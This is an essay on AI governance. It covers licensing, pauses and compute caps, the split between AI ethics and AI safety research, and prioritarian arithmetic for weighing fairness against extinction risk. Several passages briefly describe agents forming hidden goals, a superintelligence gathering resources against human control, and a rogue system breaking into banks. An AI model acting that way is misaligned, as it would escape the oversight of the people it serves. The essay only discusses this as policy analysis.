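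Licensing goes further because it reverses the burden of proof. A typical reporting rule lets a developer go ahead unless someone shows that the model is dangerous, while a licensing rule requires the developer to show first that it is safe, much as the operator of a nuclear plant must. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed such a rule for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. They also wrote that nobody has a complete list of dangerous capabilities or the tests to detect them. If so, an honest developer couldn't get a licence for the most capable models, and the rule would in effect ban them until the science improved.

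The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, made stricter proposals in 2024. Its *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* asked countries to prohibit the open release of any model trained on 10^25 FLOP or more. CFG wanted to raise this threshold if models above it proved safe, and to lower it as algorithms became more efficient. It also proposed banning "long-term planning agents", AI systems that pursue complex strategies and may form hidden goals, until developers could prove them safe. Companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks, so a broad reading of that ban would cover products in daily use.

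A conditional pause would stop development if, for example, capabilities outran safeguards. A milder version is to slow down before that point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention could keep up. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei proposed to slow.

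Earlier in 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to slow or stop when it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. But a company can always relax a condition it set for itself, so a conditional pause needs someone else to enforce it.

The strictest of these proposals, now mainly of historical interest, came from Miotti and Wasil in 2023. They proposed a global cap on training compute at 10^24 FLOP, which they described as around the size of ChatGPT. Only one international institution, staffed by scientists from all the signatory countries, could train larger models. It would also run an emergency system for halting training or withdrawing a model, with regular drills. The largest training runs have since used more than a hundred times as much compute as the cap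 allows, so it would now bar companies from training frontier models.

### What the worst off would gain

Reducing the risk of extinction protects everyone, rich or poor. If a programme lowers that risk by 0.1 percentage points, a farmer in Malawi gets the same reduction as a banker in Zurich. Poor people would probably gain more than rich people from preventing a disaster short of extinction, such as an engineered pandemic, because they are less likely to have a hospital nearby or a government that can buy vaccines early.

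Miotti and Wasil also claim that their cap would not affect the vast majority of AI development, since very few companies train models large enough to exceed it. They promise democratic oversight of the most dangerous systems and a global distribution of the benefits of safe ones. Their plan meets some of the equity agenda's demands, but it also requires poorer countries to trust the only institution that could legally build the most capable AI.

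Equal protection from disaster is valuable, but it leaves the worst off as poor as they were. Slowing AI could also hurt them. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and if he is right, more people would die because of a delay. How many of them would be poor depends on how soon the cures would have reached poor people.

The cost-benefit method is biased against poor people, because it values a life by what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying, and poor people can pay less. Shulman and Thornley use US figures to value American lives. A finance ministry using the same method in a poor country would justify spending much less to save each life.

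### The objection that the forecasts are speculative

People who hold this view concede much of the objection. Shulman and Thornley call their AI estimates the most speculative of the three, because nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens already existed when they wrote and human-level AI did not. They also note that machine learning researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording. Cotra says that even "nascent" is a generous word for the science of loss of control. The estimate reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* comes from inside a leading lab, but it is still an informed guess.

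One reply to doubts about the risk is Bengio's 2023 argument that disagreement among experts shows great uncertainty, which is reason enough for more research when so much is at stake. Shulman and Thornley add that their conclusion often requires only that the risk be above some low value. For pandemics they don't need even that assumption, because there is a historical record. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year. There is no similar record for loss of control over AI.

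Bengio and colleagues call the problem of when to act an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The possibility of extinction is a reason to risk acting too early, because extinction is permanent and governments can repeal bad rules.

The record of past forecasts is mixed. Miotti and Wasil cite Amodei's 2023 warning that within two to three years AI systems would probably enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. By 2025 several developers couldn't rule out that their models would help novices, which is weaker than showing that they would.

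Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of an AI disaster depends on what developers and governments do, rather than being fixed. This is surely right, but it makes forecasts of disaster harder to test. If no disaster happens, it will be hard to tell whether precautions prevented it or there was never any danger.

The replies are more convincing for light measures than for burdensome ones. Even a vague and modest risk justifies requiring safety tests, since little is lost if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Anyone who wants to halt large training runs worldwide needs better evidence, both that the danger is real and that the halt would reduce it.

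## Views that reject the choice

People who put fairness first and people who put preventing catastrophe first agree that someone has to choose between the two goals. Other writers reject the choice. Some think everyday harms can build up into a catastrophe, so work on one is also work on the other. Some think people can back the same policies for different reasons. Others think AI is less exceptional than the worst forecasts suggest, and that governments can handle its risks by strengthening ordinary institutions.

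### Everyday harms that add up

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that the harms Timnit Gebru warned about differed from his own worries because they did not threaten humanity's existence. Kasirzadeh (2024) disputes that division in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. The usual view, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, is that existential catastrophe comes as one sudden event, in which a superintelligent system pursues the wrong goal and gathers resources, becoming harder to stop with each gain. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years, until some trigger causes a collapse from which it never recovers.

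Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040:

1. Convincing fakes and personalised propaganda leave people unable to agree on basic facts.
2. Criminals hijack badly secured household devices and use them to attack power grids and communication networks.
3. Democracies adopt mass surveillance as authoritarian states did. People censor themselves and stop trusting institutions.
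4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.
5. A cyberattack cuts off power on three continents at once, and markets that automated trading had already made unstable collapse.
6. Riots spread. False stories deepen the divisions and hinder attempts to restore order, while AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail.
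7. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The first four steps cause harm by making society less able to recover from shocks. Suppose a severe shock comes once a decade, and society would recover from 99 out of 100 such shocks. If years of distrust and unemployment cut that to 95, the chance of permanent collapse rises from 1% to 5% per decade, even if nobody has built a more dangerous AI system. This route ends in sudden collapse, unlike gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over their roles.

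Kasirzadeh wants a different kind of oversight for each route. Central control, like that for nuclear weapons, would suit the most advanced systems. For accumulating harms, regulators in each sector would share data and watch for dangerous combinations, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

The argument is weakest on whether a collapse would be permanent. Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how fast a local crisis can become a global one. Interconnection explains why a collapse could be worldwide, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. The scenario is more convincing as a catastrophe than as an existential catastrophe, and Kasirzadeh allows for this weaker reading.

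Even if the theory is right, regulators still have to rank the harms. Kasirzadeh concedes that not every social risk has existential implications. The program that underestimated how sick Black patients were did serious harm, but it is hard to see how it would contribute to a power grid failure. A regulator guided by the theory would concentrate on surveillance, disinformation and weak infrastructure, and might rank biased hospital software near the bottom. Like Loi and colleagues' argument that injustice leads to collapse, the theory gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about some injustices, but only those that make a collapse more likely.

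### Agreement without shared reasons

One can also leave the theoretical dispute unsettled and look for common policies. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called for researchers to bridge near-term and long-term concerns about AI. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued a year later that those two labels conflate four questions: how capable the AI is, what kind of impact it has, how certain that impact is, and how extreme it is. For example, one person may worry about mass unemployment caused by very advanced AI, and another about a nuclear war started by a crude warning system. The first worry involves the more capable AI, and the second the more extreme harm, so neither person fits neatly into the near-term or long-term group.

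Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, took up this work and added an idea from constitutional law, the incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do but leave open why. Such agreements, they write, helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. They recommend the method when a shared practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to be settled soon. For example, one supporter of a law against AI-made disinformation may want to protect voters at the next election, while another may want a society that can still think clearly when far more powerful AI arrives. They can draft the law together without persuading each other. The AFL-CIO and Encode AI did something similar in 2026 when they signed the same letter in defence of state AI laws.

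Stix and Maas think that policymakers listen more to a united field, and cite two historical cases. In 2003, a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley over nanotechnology reduced the whole subject to a caricature. By contrast, the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals, persuaded officials, and helped lead to the 1972 treaty. These cases are suggestive, but the superpowers also had their own reasons to sign the treaty, so it is hard to tell how much the scientists' unity contributed.

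Stix and Maas acknowledge that the method has drawbacks. An agreement may break down without warning, because nobody has worked out which future questions it covers. It may cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Worst of all, the parties may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI", and so end their debate without getting a policy in return.

A more serious objection is that the method treats conflicts of interest as differences of theory. Emily Bender, who co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, has said that people who warn of extinction are not natural allies of those who work on present harms. Suppose a nurses' union and an AI company both call for independent testing of hospital software. The union wants the power to refuse a product that fails, and the company wants a certificate that helps it sell. Their agreement ends when a product first fails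 a test, but until then the company can advertise the union's support.

Stix and Maas's advice to stick to concrete policies would help here. If the two parties had to write down who runs the test and what happens after a failure, they would discover their conflict before signing. But they would also be less likely to sign, so the method probably works best where the parties want different things from a policy and both can get them.

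### How far the two fields ignore each other

Cooperation of this kind is rare in published research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured it across 3,555 papers in a study that first appeared in March 2026 and was later revised. For AI ethics, they used all 1,775 papers in the FAccT and AIES proceedings since 2018. For AI safety, they added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an existing collection, for a total of 1,780 papers up to July 2025.

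They then asked a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, to read each paper and give it two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions. The integration score measures how far it combines the two fields' concerns or methods. Counting scores of 3 and 4 as high produces four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
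| Disengagement: the paper keeps to its own field | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence: the two fields' concerns stand side by side, with little argument between them | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging: the paper faces the disagreements and looks for joint work | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation: the paper attacks the other field's framing | High | Low | 32 |

Excluding 19 papers whose full text was unavailable, 95.4% were disengaged from the other field. The other 163 engaged with it in ways that differed by field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other side (1.48% against 0.34%), while safety papers more often took a coexisting or bridging approach. Safety papers also mentioned ethics more often than ethics papers mentioned safety, but most papers in each field never mentioned the other (60% in safety and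 75% in ethics).

The language model scores papers imperfectly. The researchers compared its scores with their own on 272 papers, using a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Agreement was at first only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The researchers then read the model's explanations where the scores differed and changed their own scores when an explanation seemed justified, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. The later figures are not an independent check, because the model's explanations had influenced the researchers' scores.

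The checked sample included only 100 randomly chosen papers from those the model had called disengaged. If one in 50 of the papers in that group was misclassified, the model missed about 67 papers, which is a lot compared with the 163 it found. Disengagement would still be above 93%, so the main finding holds even if the counts for the smaller groups are unreliable.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the dispute, but a paper can also score low because it is about another subject. Specialisation probably explains much of the 95.4%, since an engineer who tests whether an image classifier still works in fog has no particular reason to discuss racial justice.

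They recommend connecting the fields through shared research problems, without merging the communities or their philosophies. They find that the fields already overlap on the question of whose values an AI system should follow. They also see an opportunity to connect them where one side's safeguard harms people the other side wants to protect. For example, some methods for reducing toxic language make a model's predictions more biased against marginalised groups.

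This is a real conflict, and better engineering might reduce it. But the study sets aside cases where the two fields' goals are incompatible. It also leaves out funding, lobbying and geopolitical interests, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say may be the main causes of confrontation. Leaving out disputes over who should own the technology or profit from it makes bridging look more promising.

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. But they sorted authors by the keywords in their papers, and 51% of these authors had used keywords from both fields. Many researchers evidently know both subjects,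 even if they mostly work with people from one.

Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the safety and ethics communities. Most of this concentration would exist even without a divide, because a few authors have far more collaborators than the rest. When they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Better evidence of a divide is that only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, but co-authorship data can't establish that because it shows who works together, not why.

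### Resilience for a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the catastrophic-risk agenda's view of AI. Their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. They offer this view as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a recommendation on how to treat it. They argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies.

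They expect AI to affect the economy slowly, because companies need time to build products and reorganise work, and regulation takes time too. They make a separate argument about misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for any of that. Their May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute paper, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, contrasts nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them, with resilience, which is society's ability to withstand an attack and recover from it.

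Nonproliferation worked fairly well for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such bottleneck for AI. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions would gain governments little time unless they also controlled open-weight models and everyday access to strong closed ones. Governments would then have to decide what companies and researchers may publish, and might have to do the same for the next powerful technology. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software in a similar way but eventually gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

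For cybersecurity, resilience means paying people to report flaws and helping schools, hospitals and power grids to test their own defences. For biological attacks, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Many of these measures would also help people who never think about AI risk, since secure software makes a hospital safer from ordinary criminals.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't oppose every restriction. They think voluntary tests before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they call limits on chip exports a modest measure. They judged the industry's own efforts, including Project Glasswing, important but insufficient. In that project, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a model with strong hacking abilities so they could secure their software.

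Narayanan and Kapoor's position has developed with events. In July 2026, Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. In August, the two claimed in the title of an essay that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Their *At a glance* lists the essay with the subtitle "Early evidence from two case studies". METR later found that AI was probably speeding up research at Anthropic. This doesn't contradict the essay, since the finding concerned well-specified tasks, but it makes the exception for a discontinuity more important.

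By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) had announced a research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. It would gather evidence on self-improving AI, among other things. They still expected human and organisational change to limit the pace of transformation, but wrote that adapting to advanced AI would require "dramatic institutional change". They called resilience the most neglected defence and said it must become central.

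Critics doubt that AI will stay normal for long. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, and sees no reason why it won't. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the forecast of slow economic change but is more worried about the dangers. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay reports the objection that AI develops abilities that surprise even its makers, which may justify keeping some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan can answer that resilience works whatever the source of an attack, but a government still has to know roughly what to defend.

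The hardest case for these views is a permanent loss of control over AI, because resilience cannot help society recover from a disaster that nobody can undo. It could still help by making it harder for a rogue system to break into banks or laboratories. Whether that would be enough depends on how capable the system is, and the two sides disagree about that.

Resilience also takes time and competent government. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that US policy on it has been underwhelming, because it requires many agencies to cooperate, while a restriction may need only one order from the president. If public models are only months behind the best, many hospitals will still be running old software when attackers catch up. A short delay is therefore more valuable than the contrast between resilience and nonproliferation suggests, provided that someone uses the time to fix the software.

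People who care most about distribution have another reason to be dissatisfied. Electricity is a normal technology, and hundreds of millions of people still live without it. Resilience could become just as uneven, since a rich hospital can hire a security team that a rural clinic can't afford. Resilience would serve both agendas only if governments also paid for the clinic's defences.

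## How ethics weighs unfairness now against a chance of catastrophe

A government that accepts both goals will sometimes have money for only one policy. Suppose two policies cost the same. Policy A lowers the chance that a disaster kills all 8 billion people by 0.01 percentage points, say from 0.05% to 0.04%. Policy B is certain to improve the lives of 6 million badly-off people. Comparing them under most moral theories requires a number for how well the rest of each person's life goes. Suppose dying now counts as 0, an average remaining life counts as 49, and policy B raises each beneficiary from 4 to 9. These numbers are made up, and they keep the two policies close enough that a change in moral assumptions can change which one is better.

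### From simple totals to priority for the worse off

A policy's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Policy A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 8 billion people, so it saves 800,000 lives in expectation, worth 39.2 million units of well-being (800,000 × 49). Policy B is worth 30 million units (6 million × 5). Utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total well-being, therefore favours A.

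This calculation assumes that a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everyone is as good as saving 800,000 people for certain. Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) points out that the standard axioms of rational choice let people be as cautious as they like about gambling with lives. The axioms don't even require someone to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people to a 51% chance of saving ten. Tarsney thinks a complete theory should require that, which seems right. So an official can rationally give policy A less weight because it is a gamble, but needs some rule for how much less.

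The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines prioritarianism as adding up people's well-being after applying a function that rises more and more slowly, so that the same gain counts for more when a person is worse off. The square root is one such function. Raising someone's well-being from 4 to 9 adds 1 to the total, because the square root goes from 2 to 3, while raising someone from 44 to 49 adds only about 0.37.

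Policy B now scores 6 million. Policy A scores 5.6 million in expectation, because each life it saves goes from 0 to 49 and adds 7, so B wins narrowly. If the rule raises well-being to the power of 0.75 instead of taking the square root, it gives less priority to the worse off, and A wins by 14.8 million to 14.2 million. Someone can therefore give priority to the worse off and still put preventing catastrophe first. A sufficientarian who counts well-being only up to a minimum of 9 would favour B much more clearly, by 30 million to 7.2 million.

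### Weighing outcomes or prospects

The calculation so far applies the weight to the lives in each possible outcome, then multiplies the result by that outcome's probability. Philosophers call this ex post prioritarianism. Ex ante prioritarianism instead applies the weight to each person's prospects before the outcome is known.

An average person alive today can expect almost 49 units. Policy A raises that expectation by 0.0049 and its square root by about 0.00035. Across 8 billion people, the increases in the square root add up to 2.8 million, half the ex post score. The ex ante score is lower because it treats each person saved as someone with good prospects who becomes slightly safer, while the ex post rule treats the same person as someone at zero, the worst position.

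The ex post and ex ante rules both have awkward results. The encyclopedia describes a patient, Anandi, who is equally likely to develop a severe or a slight impairment and needs treatment before doctors know which. One treatment would leave her at 4 or 7, the other at 2 or 10. The second is better for her in expectation (6 against 5.5), but the ex post rule favors the first, although nobody else gains from it. The ex ante rule avoids this mistake but has a different problem. If a coin toss will put one of two people at 80 and the other at 20, each expects 50, so the rule ranks the toss equal to giving both 50 for certain, even though the toss is sure to leave someone at 20.

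Marc Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations* proposes a third rule. For each possible outcome, the rule finds the level of well-being that would be equally good if everyone had it, then averages those levels, weighted by probability. The rule acts like ex ante weighting when a risk creates no inequality. Extinction creates none because everyone lives or dies together. Policy B wins under this rule too, by almost the same ratio as under the ex ante rule.

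If humanity's survival would also allow ten future generations, each of 8 billion people at 49, then Policy A protects eleven generations instead of one.

| Rule | Policy A (millions) | Policy B (millions) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple total | 39.2 | 30 | A |
| Square root of outcomes (ex post) | 5.6 | 6 | B |
| Square root of prospects (ex ante) | 2.8 | 6 | B |
| Ex post, with ten future generations | 61.6 | 6 | A |
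| Ex ante, with ten future generations | 30.8 | 6 | A |

The last two rows assume that policy B's benefits end with the people it helps. If it also lifted 6 million people in each of the ten later generations, it would score 66 million and win again under the ex post rule. These rows also apply prioritarianism to choices that affect which people exist. Some of its supporters reject that use, including Derek Parfit, whose 1991 lecture made the view prominent and who thought it could not apply to such choices.

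### What the totals leave out

Some egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself, regardless of its effect on anyone's well-being. Parfit objected that, on this view, a misfortune that brought the well-off down to everyone else's level would be an improvement in one respect. The same objection applies to extinction, which would level everyone down completely.

Relational egalitarians avoid this problem because, like Young, they care about whether people can dominate, exclude or look down on one another. Policy B's score may leave out what matters to them. For example, a right of appeal against unfair software might remove a serious wrong while barely changing anyone's well-being. Relational egalitarians also have a strong reason to prevent a permanent seizure of power, even by rulers who would keep everyone comfortable. Their theory offers less guidance on extinction, which would end both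 good and bad relations.

The totals also leave out where a risk comes from. A risk from an asteroid gets the same score as an equal risk from a company's new model, but the company chooses to impose its risk on people who never agreed to it. Suppose a factory stores explosives beside a village and the owners keep all the profits. The villagers can say that this wrongs them even if nothing explodes. If the villagers are correct, stopping the company is more like enforcing a right than handing out a benefit, and policy A doesn't need a higher score than policy B.

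Requiring consent from everyone put at risk would forbid nearly everything, since even driving endangers strangers. One reply is that a risk is acceptable if the people who bear it also benefit from the activity, as most people benefit from roads. Frontier AI does badly on this test, because a farmer without electricity bears the risk of extinction and may get little or nothing in return. Advocates of preventing catastrophe can use this argument to call for lowering the risk, and advocates of fair distribution can use it to call for sharing the gains. But sharing the gains doesn't resolve the objection about consent, since people can receive a payment without having agreed to the risk.

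Precautions also impose burdens on people without their consent. A patient who dies because a pause delayed a cure never agreed to the pause. Many people think endangering someone is worse than delaying help, which would favour the precaution, but that is a further moral claim that can't be derived from the numbers.

### Who decides which risks count

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that a small and unusual group has shaped the study of existential risk around its own values. They call its outlook the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism with strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that more happy lives always make the world better. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. A humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years with modest technology would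 therefore fall into the same category as one wiped out by nuclear war.

Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people would accept this. They cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also note that the field's main research centres are at a few elite universities and that much of its money comes from very rich donors. They want researchers to study what could cause extinction separately from how bad it would be, and to put policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens. They expect such assemblies to make fewer mistakes because their members think in more varied ways.

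The criticism is strongest against definitions that assume one group's idea of utopia. It is much weaker against policy A, which would save people who are already alive, and Cremer and Kemp themselves expect most people to agree that extinction is worth avoiding. Assemblies also leave people out. One in France would represent neither Malawians nor people not yet born, though both have a stake in the decision. The criticism also applies to policy B, because somebody had to decide that its beneficiaries' lives were worth 4, probably without asking them.

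### Duties to people who do not yet exist

Future people get no vote on the risks they inherit, and Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, add that they can't defend their interests through markets either. This is a fairness argument for protecting them, but it is stronger for people who will exist than for people who might. Someone who later drinks water polluted by a government's carelessly buried toxic waste has a complaint, but if humanity dies out, the people who would have come later never exist to have one.

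Some philosophers therefore hold that adding a miserable life makes the world worse, but adding a happy one does not make it better. If they are right, extinction is terrible because of what it does to the living, and the ten future generations add nothing to policy A's score. However, this asymmetry seems to imply that it would be better if people stopped having children, since a few children will have miserable lives and no number of happy ones could make up for them. A weaker version avoids this by counting happy lives as good but giving misery more weight. In the worked comparison, under the ex post rule, the ten generations together need to count for only about a tenth as much as people now alive for A to overtake B.

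People who count future lives fully face Shulman and Thornley's objection that their view demands too much sacrifice. Tarsney and Teruji Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), ask how much welfare the present generation should give up to avoid an existential catastrophe. If welfare is simply added up, policy A would justify a sacrifice from each person alive of 0.0049 units if only they count, 0.054 units if ten later generations also count, and all 49 units if 10,000 later generations do.

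Longtermists can answer that real policies require far less. But Justice Everywhere's *Bednets versus Rocket Ships* argues that many small decisions in favour of the far future can together seriously harm people alive now, even if no single decision does. It compares this to a law that doesn't mention a minority but moves resources away from it over a decade. Similarly, a government that always chose policy A would leave policy B's 6 million people at 4.

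### How much future there is to protect

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts much of the longtermists' ethics for the sake of argument but disputes their arithmetic. *High risk, low reward* starts with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value and the same risk of extinction. At a risk of 20% per century, the future has an expected value of only four centuries, while at 0.1% it is worth almost a thousand. Surviving this century is therefore worth less in a more dangerous world, because humanity will probably die out soon afterwards. Even removing all of this century's risk would add no more than the value of one century.

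In this model, a fixed-size cut in risk, such as policy A's, is worth more when the background risk is low. If each generation lasts a century and the risk is 20%, policy A protects the equivalent of five generations, counting the present one. That is fewer than eleven, but A's ex post score is still 28 million, against B's 6 million. Thorstad's argument therefore counts strongly against calling the prevention of extinction astronomically valuable, but only weakly against policy A. Thorstad also allows that some prevention may be worth its cost for the sake of people alive today.

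Longtermists can still assign enormous value to reducing existential risk if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1% per century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth only 0.4 centuries. Thorstad doubts that wisdom, wealth or space settlement will end the danger soon. A colony on Mars, for example, would do little to protect people from a hostile superintelligence.

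But Thorstad leaves open whether AI could end the dangerous period. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that superintelligence may be a danger humanity faces only once. If building it is impossible, or if people survive its arrival, the danger may largely pass. A benign system might also suppress other threats. The essay puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%.

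Even the lower figure makes a large difference. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century and a 5% chance that it falls to 0.1% after this one. Policy A then protects the equivalent of about 55 generations instead of five. The estimate's weakness is the 5%, which the essay calls a subjective judgement. A benign system that controlled every threat for ever would also be an extreme concentration of power.

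*Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers, 2025) summarises Thorstad's second objection, which is that longtermists assume the population will grow to fill the available resources, although birth rates have fallen as countries have become richer. In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt replies that people may create vast numbers of digital minds, and that selection will probably raise birth rates again. Nobody knows whether digital minds would have any well-being.

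In the same discussion, Trammell answers Thorstad by citing Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's argument that donating to asteroid monitoring does more than twice as much long-term good as donating to the best global charity does in the short term. This is good evidence that some long-term work is worthwhile, but astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead, and nobody can predict AI's development that far ahead.

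### Tiny chances and unreliable estimates

Choosing by expected value leads to strange decisions when the stakes are vast and the probabilities tiny. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger who claims to be a wizard offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if there is any chance the offer is real, a large enough promise gives handing over the wallet a higher expected value than keeping it. Cremer and Kemp suggest ignoring dangers that fall below some threshold of plausibility.

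A threshold also has a flaw, because small risks can add up. If officials ignored every risk below 1 in 100,000, twenty companies could each add a risk of 1 in 200,000 and together create a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster that no official had to consider. The case for policy A doesn't need trillions of future people, and people wear seat belts to avoid much smaller chances of death, so policy A isn't a Pascal's mugging.

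Unreliable probabilities are a bigger problem for policy A. Under the ex post rule, policy A loses if it cuts the risk by 0.010 percentage points and wins if it cuts it by 0.011, and no method can measure so small a difference. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) tries to make estimates more disciplined by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then examining four ways humanity might be saved. This makes people's reasoning easier to inspect, but small disagreements multiply. The chance of destruction is about 6% if each of the four has a 50% chance of failing once those before it have failed, but 41% if each has an 80% chance.

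A rough estimate can still settle a choice if every plausible value leads to the same choice. Policy B has the advantage that a government can try it in a few districts and measure the results, whereas nobody can test whether a policy prevents extinction.

### Which disagreements are about values

If policy A cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the figure Shulman and Thornley assumed for their much larger package, it would beat policy B under every rule described here, even if only people now alive counted. If it cut the risk by 0.001 points, it would lose under all of them unless future generations counted. So a tenfold disagreement about the facts, which is common in this field, can matter more than the choice between utilitarianism and prioritarianism.

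The factual questions are how likely a catastrophe is, how much a policy would reduce that risk, how long humanity would otherwise last, and whether gains for the poor persist. Better evidence could narrow these disagreements, though some only slowly. Evidence cannot settle the moral questions of how much extra weight the worse off deserve, whether imposing a risk without consent is wrong in itself, and whether people who may never exist have any claim on the living. In the worked comparison, the last of these moral questions affects the result most. Counting ten future generations multiplies policy A's score by eleven, while judging prospects instead of outcomes only halves it.

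Cremer and Kemp's complaint involves both kinds of disagreement. Researchers can test whether citizens' assemblies judge risks better than specialists. But whether people are entitled to a say in the risks they bear, even if specialists would judge those risks better, is a question about values.

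## Whether the two agendas compete for attention and money

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* called on people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay replying to their editorial, points out that the subject had by then reached the White House and 10 Downing Street. The editors' complaint rests on a factual claim, known as crowding out, that attention and resources devoted to preventing catastrophe leave the equity agenda with less than it would otherwise have.

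Suppose a foundation raises its AI safety grants from $10 million to $30 million and its AI fairness grants from $5 million to $6 million. Fairness's share of the money falls from a third to a sixth, but safety has crowded out fairness only if the foundation would have given fairness more than $6 million had it not funded safety.

Häggström explains why concern about AI safety could either reduce or increase the attention and money that go to AI ethics. If people have a fixed amount of both for AI's effects on society, any increase for safety work leaves less for ethics work. But alarm about AI may also increase the total, and ethics work gains if enough of the increase goes to it. The effect may differ for public concern, donations, government staff and computer chips, because some of these can grow much faster than others.

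### Public concern and legislators' time

The best evidence is about the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from the first half of 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses before collecting data. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

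Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The effects on those ratings were:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
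|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
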